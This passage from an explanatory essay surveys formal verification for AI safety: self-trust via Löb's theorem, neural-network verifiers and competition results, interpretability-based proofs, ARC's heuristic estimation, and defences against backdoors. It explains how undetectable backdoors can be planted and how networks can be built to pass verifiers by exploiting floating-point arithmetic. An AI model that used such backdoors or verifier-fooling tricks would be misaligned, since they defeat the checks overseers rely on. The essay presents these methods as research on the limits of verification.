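Let P be the statement "releasing this virus is safe". If the agent could prove its general principle in S, it could prove the principle for this P. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that releasing the virus is safe. The same argument applies to every other action, so the agent could prove that any action is safe.

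The agent could instead use a stronger system, consisting of S plus the assumption that S is reliable. It could then trust a successor that uses S alone. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, and in the simplest version of this scheme, no weaker system is left after a fixed number of generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

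A fixed checker avoids the obstacle because people vouch for it, based on their own reasons for trusting the proof system, so no version of the AI has to. However, the AI must then be unable to tamper with the checker, and someone has to find a new safety proof for every version.

Later work has tried replacing proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and in *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport used this to sketch some first positive results. They study agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. One such agent picks a single plan at the outset that covers every situation. For any plan in which it modifies itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without the modification. If only outward behaviour affects the payoff, the two plans are equally good,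 so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues don't find this satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself, and no powerful agent could work out such a plan anyway. For an agent that decides one step at a time, their first theorem assumes that its separate decisions never work against each other, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then replace it with narrower assumptions, for instance that a self-modification changes the agent's response in only one situation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of later notes, relaxes one of these by allowing the agent to be slightly wrong about its own future choices. The error carries over into the result, so it has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and the notes don't guarantee that it will.

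Even a complete theorem of this kind would only show that the agent has no reason to change itself. An agent that started with a slightly wrong aim would keep it.

Developers of today's self-improving agents don't rely on proofs of either kind. These coding agents edit their own software, and the developers favour the versions that score highest on programming tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports a mismatch between these scores and an agent's potential for further self-improvement. A high score is therefore an unreliable guide even to how capable an agent's successors will be, and the tests weren't designed to measure safety.

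## How are properties of neural networks proved today?

Verifiers, programs that prove properties of neural networks, can now handle some networks with millions of weights. The properties they prove are claims about a network's inputs and outputs, and most are narrow. A typical one is that no slight change to a particular photo will change the label the network gives it.

### A network with two units

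Many of these networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which apply the rule mentioned earlier of replacing negatives with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Take a network with a single input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose y must never go above 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so y is at most 1. A verifier needs a method that also works on networks that nobody can understand by inspection.

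The method that takes the least computation is to track intervals. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the two units as independent when both depend on the same x. They can't both output 1 at once, since the first does so only when x is 1 and the second only when x is −1.

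Splitting into cases fixes this. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero and y = x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and y = −x. Either way y is at most 1, which proves the property.

The verifier can also avoid splitting by replacing each unit with a straight line that never runs below it:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds these two lines, x cancels out, which again shows that y is at most 1. This bound is exact here, but in most networks the lines leave gaps, and the gaps add up from layer to layer.

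Splitting covers every possibility, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off, so n units have 2ⁿ combinations. In the example only two of the four combinations matter, because x and −x can't both be positive. If each of the n units had its own input, all 2ⁿ could occur. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

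### Reluplex and the worst case

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as a single layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reached 300 units by waiting longer before splitting units into cases. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities, which can't handle the bend in a ReLU on its own. Reluplex therefore treats a unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily lets their values break the ReLU rule. It starts from a guess, repairs one broken rule at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

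Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers had replaced a two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

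One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours, or about 11 minutes each on average. Proving another property, about distant, slower aircraft, took nearly 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. A third attempt at a proof failed after 11 hours, but it was useful because Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table.

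Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast method that always works for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is true", some of which may say "false" instead, and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check the clause above:

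1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. So anyone who could quickly prove or refute "the total stays below n" for every such network could quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

Like the undecidability theorems, this result is about the worst case, so a verifier may still be fast on the networks people care about, and even on networks built from logic puzzles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all 100 networks in a set made from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

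### Bounds first, splitting second

The winner of that competition, α,β-CROWN, tries straight-line bounds first and splits only where they fail. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how it works.

1. The verifier finds a range for the input of every unit. If the range runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, this is the line (z + 1)/2 from the example. For the lower line, any slope from 0 to 1 will do, as long as the line passes through zero.
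2. Working backwards from the output, the verifier replaces each unit with its lines until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the original input. The highest value of such a function is easy to find.
3. It adjusts the slopes of the lines, one for each unit, to make the bounds as tight as possible. These slopes are the α in the name.
4. If the bounds still don't settle the matter, it splits a unit into its on and off cases and computes new bounds for each. It drops every case that the new bounds prove safe and splits the others again. This is called branch and bound. Extra variables, the β in the name, build the split into the bounds, so that a graphics processor (GPU) can work on thousands of cases at once.

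A verifier that stops after step 3 may return "don't know", but if its arithmetic is exact, it never labels an unsafe network safe. Step 4 guarantees a definite answer, given unlimited time.

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. In the 2026 competition, three of them settled all 186 cases based on the aircraft networks, with a limit of just under two minutes per case. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds each for many of them. Part of the improvement comes from GPUs, which Reluplex did not use.

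GPU memory is another limit, because the weights and bounds normally have to fit on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone take up about four gigabytes. They tried splitting the work between two GPUs. One scheme halved peak memory but had to use intervals for some of the middle layers, which shifted the final bounds by up to about 6 in a network with four layers of 256 units and by nearly 800 in one with six layers. Another scheme left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. More hardware therefore helps with memory, but it does not reduce the exponential number of cases.

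### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee without examining the network's internals. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its standard form in 2019. The developer adds random noise to every pixel of a photo, runs the network on many noisy copies, and takes the most common answer. This majority vote is a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to it instead of the original network.

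Let p be the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, q the share that get the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The vote can't change as long as the total change to the photo is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Developers often assume the worst case, in which the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, and set q = 1 − p. This simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p). If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is about 0.64.

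The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the network's answers around the photo, in which a flat boundary separates the inputs that get the winning answer from all the others. In that case, if a share p of the noisy copies falls on the winning side, the photo is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the boundary. Moving the photo to the boundary puts half of the copies on each side, so the vote is tied.

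Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer must estimate it from a sample. Cohen and his colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%, so each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. More samples can make that chance smaller but never zero. The deployed system also has to take a vote for every answer, which requires many times more computation.

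The method works on networks of any size or design, but the certified changes are small. Cohen and his colleagues could certify 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard set of photos, against changes of up to 0.5, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a photo, is about a third of one brightness step out of 255. More noise would increase the radius but make the photos harder to recognise.

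### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP, the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, takes place every year on standard hardware. The 2025 round had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 round had 13 verifiers and 24 sets, with 3,373 cases in all. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 cases (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Its makers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

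The 94% is a little flattering. Nearly a third of the cases concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights, and without them the share falls to 91%. The results also vary a lot between kinds of network, as these figures for α,β-CROWN show:

| Network | Weights | Property | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Same class for a whole box of inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 |
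| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after a tiny change to every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after a small change to every pixel | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

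VGG-16 has 138 million weights, but its size makes verifiers look more capable than they are, because some of its cases allow a change to only a single pixel. A change that small leaves most units fixed on or off, so the verifier has few units to split on. The transformers have about 1/2,000 as many weights, but α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of their cases.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. One of the image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe labels 84% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN can prove the label correct for 66% of the images when every pixel value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps labels only 57% of ordinary images correctly, and the label can be proved correct for 35%. Even on networks trained in this way, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5%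 of 60,000 cases, with more than 16 minutes allowed for each. The competition included 60 cases from this collection, chosen for their difficulty, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

### Transformers and language models

Today's chatbots are transformers, which are harder to verify because of a step called attention. Attention scores how relevant each piece of the input is to each of the others. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If one weight goes up, the sum of the others has to go down, so a verifier that bounds each weight separately loses a lot of precision.

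Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a way to bound softmax with less loss of precision. Suppose the verifier knows a range for each score and wants the lowest possible value of a weighted average whose weights come from softmax. They proved that this lowest value always occurs when every score is at the top or bottom of its range. With 16 scores there are 65,536 such combinations, but once the verifier sorts the values being averaged, it needs to check only 17.

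The new method was tested on small networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones. When every pixel value could change by 3% of its range, the share of correctly classified images with a certificate rose from 20% to 78%. On all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to only 1.2%. The method is a real advance, but on a task far simpler than holding a conversation.

The vision transformers at VNN-COMP had only two or three layers because their designers kept them small enough to verify. The verifier ACT is listed as proving all 200 of their properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result needs some caution because the designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so this set would not expose a verifier that wrongly declares networks safe. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect or unsupported answers on other sets.

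The sentence classifiers are the closest example to chatbot safety. Some detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and others deal with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The designers collected rewordings of a sentence, treated each list as a point, and drew the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier had to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the right class. The property held in 418 cases and failed in 662, though a point that gets the wrong class may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new rewording could land outside the box.

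Researchers are also working on proofs about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes what would be needed to carry certificates through the layers of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and of models on the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) aims to avoid working through the network's layers by matching kinds of transformer with simpler machines that mathematicians already know how to analyse. Another hope is that understanding how a network computes its answers will make proofs shorter.

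None of this comes close to proving that the assistant will never help cause a mass-casualty event. None of the problems at VNN-COMP involves proving anything about what a chatbot writes.

### Most proofs are local

A robustness certificate covers only one input and small changes to it. Proving that a network labels one photo of a stop sign correctly after any small change does not prove that it will label a different photo correctly. Anyone trying to break a guarantee about an assistant's behaviour can therefore send a request that is far from every certified one.

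Katz and colleagues also considered global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs get similar outputs. To check it, they ran two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of units and removes the restriction to a small region. They completed this check only for small networks.

Verifiers can prove some properties of simple neural network controllers for every state within fixed limits. One VNN-COMP set contains 12 such cases, from control tasks with two to six variables, in which the verifier must show that a system that starts out safe will stay safe. Three verifiers settled all 12. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights, and their designers could write equations for how the controlled system moves. Those equations let the result cover what the system does next as well as what the network outputs, but nobody has such equations for the people who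 talk to a chatbot.

Even a local guarantee can cover the wrong neighbourhood of inputs. A photo looks the same after a small change to every pixel, but a sentence's natural neighbours are its paraphrases, and the numbers that represent them may be quite far apart. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* compared two attention heads, parts of a transformer that each carry out their own attention step, in BERT-tiny. Certificates for a small ball around each sentence could not distinguish the two heads, but certificates for a region fitted to paraphrases could.

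### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format doesn't have enough digits to store 100,000,001. If the computer then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding 1, it gets 1.

Someone could exploit this to get an unsafe network verified, by building one that computes this sum and behaves safely only if the result is 1. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a verifier would correctly prove that the network is safe. On a machine that adds the numbers in the other order, the network would do something else. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic in this way, and every verifier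 they tested gave wrong results. Some verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, but the proof also has to cover the rounding of the machine that will run the network.

Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a trick by accident. The trick matters most when the network's developer badly wants it to pass verification. A developer could require the network to run on one fixed machine with a fixed order of operations and verify that exact setup, but Szász and colleagues argue that such proofs take much more computation.

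Verifiers also make ordinary mistakes. Eight of the 13 at VNN-COMP 2026 received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or an invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark that its own team had designed with hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that report false properties as proved. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a simpler program can check it. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and the organisers of VNN-COMP want to require it eventually.

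### When the weights change

A certificate is about one particular set of weights. In the example with two units, suppose that further training changes the weight on the first unit's input from 1 to 1.6:

y = ReLU(1.6x) + ReLU(−x)

At x = 1 the output is now 1.6, over the limit of 1.5. The old proof is still correct, but only for the network as it was before the change.

A proof can allow for some change in the weights. If the weights on x and −x both stay between 0.5 and 1.5, y never goes above 1.5. The developer could prove this once and then let the network learn within that range. NNV, one of the verifiers at VNN-COMP, can already handle small changes to the weights. However, the range has to be narrow enough for the proof to work, and a system that is supposed to learn a whole profession may need weights well outside it.

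Otherwise, the developer has to rerun the verifier after every update and hold back any version that fails. This would be practical for networks as small as those in the aircraft system. It would be much harder for a system like the one Sutskever has described, which would keep learning on the job after release, especially if thousands of copies were learning different things and each needed its own certificate.

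Even occasional retraining means redoing proofs. When Katz and colleagues found, using Reluplex, that the aircraft network's advice was inconsistent with the table, they wrote that retraining would deal with the problem. The retrained network would then need new proofs of everything they had already proved about the old one.

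## Can interpretability make proofs about large models feasible?

So far, interpretability has led to useful proofs only about very small networks and about single layers of somewhat larger ones. A variant of the example in the previous section shows why researchers hope for more. Take 150 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a network with 300 units:

y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₅₀) + ReLU(−x₁₅₀)

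A verifier that relied only on splitting the problem into cases would have to check 2¹⁵⁰ of them. Someone who notices that each pair of units computes an absolute value can prove in one line that y is at most 150.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A developer who recovered a network's algorithm this way could replace the network with ordinary code and verify the code, as Tegmark and Omohundro hope to do. The developer could instead keep the network and use the algorithm to shorten a proof about it.

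### Replacing a network with code

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a tool that turns small networks into Python code. The networks are recurrent, meaning they process a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. One network added two binary numbers, a task that requires remembering only whether to carry a 1. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of its hidden states, the points fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output digit and the carried digit. MIPS labels such clusters, makes a table of which cluster follows which for every input, and looks for a short formula that fits the table. For this task, it found the standard school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the 1.

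Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a tool for verifying programs, to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers that were never tested. The proof is about the code, so it only helps someone who runs the code instead of the network.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that had to guess each program from examples, solved 30 and failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The networks were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state, and 16 of the tasks needed only one. Michaud and colleagues had also left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Even so, MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. In some failures, noise put wrong entries in the table. In others, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, which doesn't form clusters.

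There may be no short program that does what a chatbot does, so Hayes, Li and Andreas tried to replace only the attention heads of language models in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026). They gave another language model examples of how strongly each head links the words of a text, and asked it for a Python function that predicts those links from the text alone. In Llama-3B, which has 672 heads, the best programs' predictions overlapped with the real patterns by 79% on average. Across three models, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

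These figures make the programs look better than they are. Many heads link everything to the first word of the text, which is easy to imitate, and in one of the models, deleting the best-matched heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. Most of the model's weights also remain in place, as opaque as before. Because the match is approximate, a proof about the code doesn't carry over to the model.

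### Shorter proofs about the network itself

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten the proof without changing the network. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, few enough to run a transformer on all of them. Doing so establishes its exact accuracy (99.92% on average) but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the list would multiply the number of possible lists by 64.

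Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that the transformers give much more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of the order of the list, and then copy whichever number gets the most attention. For instance, 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40.

This let them check far fewer lists. Take the list 5, 20, 41, 12. The transformer's output mixes contributions from the four numbers, so if it answers 41 for every simpler list of the same kind, such as 5, 5, 41, 12 and 20, 20, 41, 12, it must also answer 41 for the original. It is therefore enough to check lists with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies in all, and the shorter proofs mostly guaranteed less:

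| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the transformer on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two sets of weights with simple approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

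Unlike most of the certificates in the previous section, these guarantees cover every possible input. But they only guarantee average accuracy, and a figure of 95.3% allows a wrong answer on nearly one list in twenty. A guarantee like that couldn't show that an assistant will never help cause a mass-casualty event.

The last row of the table shows what goes wrong. The transformer's attention rule comes from multiplying four matrices of weights, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. In their product, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But multiplying the matrices out would make the proof too long, so a short proof has to allow for the remainders combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error can be orders of magnitude larger than the error itself.

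The sum of 100 errors, each either +1 or −1, could be as large as 100, but if the signs are unrelated, its size will typically be about 10. A proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that even when such errors don't build up across a network's layers, there is often no short explanation of why.

A more complete explanation of a network can lead to shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) showed this by applying the method to networks that had learned to combine the elements of a group, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, which currently seems a more realistic use for them than certifying models.

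Writing each proof by hand was another obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one short list of active features. The proof tracks the error of that description from layer to layer:

error after layer n ≤ K × (error after layer n − 1) + new error in layer n

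K is an upper limit on how much a layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after ten layers is above 10. For a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the bound on the whole model was too loose to prove anything, though the bounds on individual layers of one type were tight enough to prove something.

### Explanations that don't match the model

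Many explanations of language models actually describe a simpler network that researchers train to imitate one layer. In an example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), the imitation's most active features for one request concerned growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording that kept the meaning, they concerned workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on these features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

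Ladner and Althoff adapted neural network verifiers to prove limits on how far the imitation can differ from the model when someone rewords a sentence. In GPT-2, the gap grew in the later layers, arguably until the features meant little. Retraining the imitation of one layer cut the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably survived rewording. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, whose prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the mildest rewordings. The proofs also cover each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model.

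Other researchers have proved properties of circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents methods for finding circuits that provably agree with the full network over a continuous range of inputs, and tests the methods on vision models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) provides guarantees that a circuit is stable, but warns that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

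Complete explanations are very rare. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has published a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest one ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed.

### Estimates instead of proofs

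The main response of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to give up on certainty and use heuristic arguments in place of proofs. ARC describes its research on its website as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu based these heuristic arguments on the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

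For example, how many of the numbers from 1 to 1,200 are divisible by both 4 and 6? A quarter are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6. If the two were unrelated, the share divisible by both would be 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, or 50 numbers. But both kinds of number are always even. Half of all numbers are even, and of those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, or 100 numbers, which is exactly right. A proof that used only the original two shares could show only that there are at most 200.

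The same presumption deals with the errors that spoil compact proofs, because unrelated errors mostly cancel. But an estimate can be badly wrong if it misses a connection. Suppose an assistant writes a dangerous reply in one conversation in 10,000, and a filter misses one dangerous reply in 1,000. If the two failures are presumed unrelated, a dangerous reply gets through in one conversation in 10 million. But if the odd wording that misleads the assistant also misleads the filter, the true rate could be a thousand times higher.

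### Very rare outputs

Heuristic arguments would be most useful for failures too rare to show up in tests. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), a paper by ARC's researchers, starts from a simple safety scheme in which developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for kinds of input that set it off, and train the model to avoid such outputs. But if developers searched by running the model on random inputs, they would probably miss the rarest failures.

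ARC therefore wants to compute estimates from the weights. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any computation with random inputs, some "mechanistic" estimate of this kind is at least as good at estimating the average output as running the computation on random samples. For a single ReLU whose input follows a standard bell curve, a short calculation gives an average output of about 0.40 without any sampling. For a whole network, the method passes an approximate description of the possible values from layer to layer.

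In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested early methods for estimating how often a transformer would predict a particular unlikely word. The transformers had up to four layers, and the true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the transformer about 65,000 times. Methods that extrapolated from the transformer's internal values beat plain sampling. Importance sampling, which seeks out inputs that make the rare word more likely and then corrects for that bias, did better still. Hilton says in his talk *Low probability estimation* that the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler models.

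The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the main result of that work so far. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best mechanistic estimates sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was larger for rare events. With the computation needed to run the network a million times, the method could sometimes estimate the probability of a one-in-100-million event to within 30%.

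However, these networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything. The method starts by assuming that the values in each layer roughly follow a bell curve, then tracks the simplest departures from it. Training can make more complicated departures important. ARC hopes to supply "advice" about which ones to track, updated at every step of training, but hasn't yet shown how. The method also works poorly on deeper networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, starting with networks of eight hidden layers.

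In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to other random problems, such as estimating what share of the possible answers solves a random 3-SAT puzzle. ARC's researchers also conjectured that mechanistic estimates could always do strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit. The researchers hoped for mechanistic estimates whose squared errors add up to a finite total. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, published on December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported that this is possible for several kinds of problem but not in general. The counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found, doesn't refute the original principle, because that only requires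 mechanistic estimates to match sampling.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes how the parts of this approach might eventually work together. Developers would watch for structure as training adds it to a model, turn that structure into advice, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate, all without needing to see a failure first. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a series of posts on the obstacles, including *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which discusses how to find the explanations. The hope is that training could find them much as it finds the model itself, but someone would first have to work out what to reward.

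### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

All this assumes that an explanation exists. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, which Neyman set out in 2025, is a precise version of that assumption. It concerns reversible circuits that turn a 3n-bit input into a 3n-bit output, where reversible means that the input can always be recovered from the output. Here, a circuit is "special" if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

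With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each of them has about a one-in-1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,000 such cases. A circuit with none at all must have some structure that prevents them. The conjecture is that there is a fast checker, V, with two properties:

- for every special circuit, some reasonably short explanation makes V accept
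- for 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes V accept

V may sometimes accept a circuit that isn't special, so an explanation may not be a proof. If V never accepted such a circuit, every special circuit would have a short proof, which most complexity theorists would find very surprising. A later paper by John Dunbar, listed in Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, uses wide neural networks as the baseline instead.

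For AI safety, the special property would be something like "this model never causes a catastrophe". Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an explanation exists, and finding that explanation could take an impossibly long time.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when an input carries a secret mark. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under common cryptographic assumptions, a malicious supplier can give some networks backdoors that nobody inspecting them can detect in a reasonable time.

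Their simplest construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a signature checker to the network. If one part of an input is a valid signature of the rest, the network gives the answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Testers can't forge a valid signature and won't come across one by chance.

Someone with access to the weights could spot the checker. A second construction hides the backdoor from them too, but only in simple networks where the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. The supplier draws the random weights from a slightly skewed distribution that nobody without the key can tell from the correct one. Anyone with the key can then change the network's answer to nearly any input by altering the input slightly.

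This limits verifiers as well as interpretability. If a fast verifier never certified a backdoored network but certified a fair share of the honest ones, anyone could use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. A fast verifier that has only the weights and training data, and never certifies a backdoored network, must therefore return "don't know" for almost every honest network of this kind.

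As with the undecidability theorems, developers have more options when they build the network themselves. They could take the random numbers from a public source, which would rule out the skewed weights. Winer's plan to collect explanations during training might also help, because it doesn't depend on decoding the finished weights. Developers have neither option with a network from an untrusted supplier, and an AI system that helps to train its successor may be such a supplier.

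It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues showed this in 2024 for cases where the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. If the correct answer f(x) is linear, for instance, then for any r:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

A user can pick r at random and run the network on x + r and r, so the network never receives the marked input x. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for the correct reply to a chat message.

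ARC's 2024 paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies a different defence, in which the defender only has to recognise the secret mark when it appears in an input, and the attacker can't choose the mark. If the network's function is easy to learn from examples, the defender can train a fresh copy on ordinary inputs and look for disagreements between the two. But the paper proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size.

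### Anthropic's change of priorities

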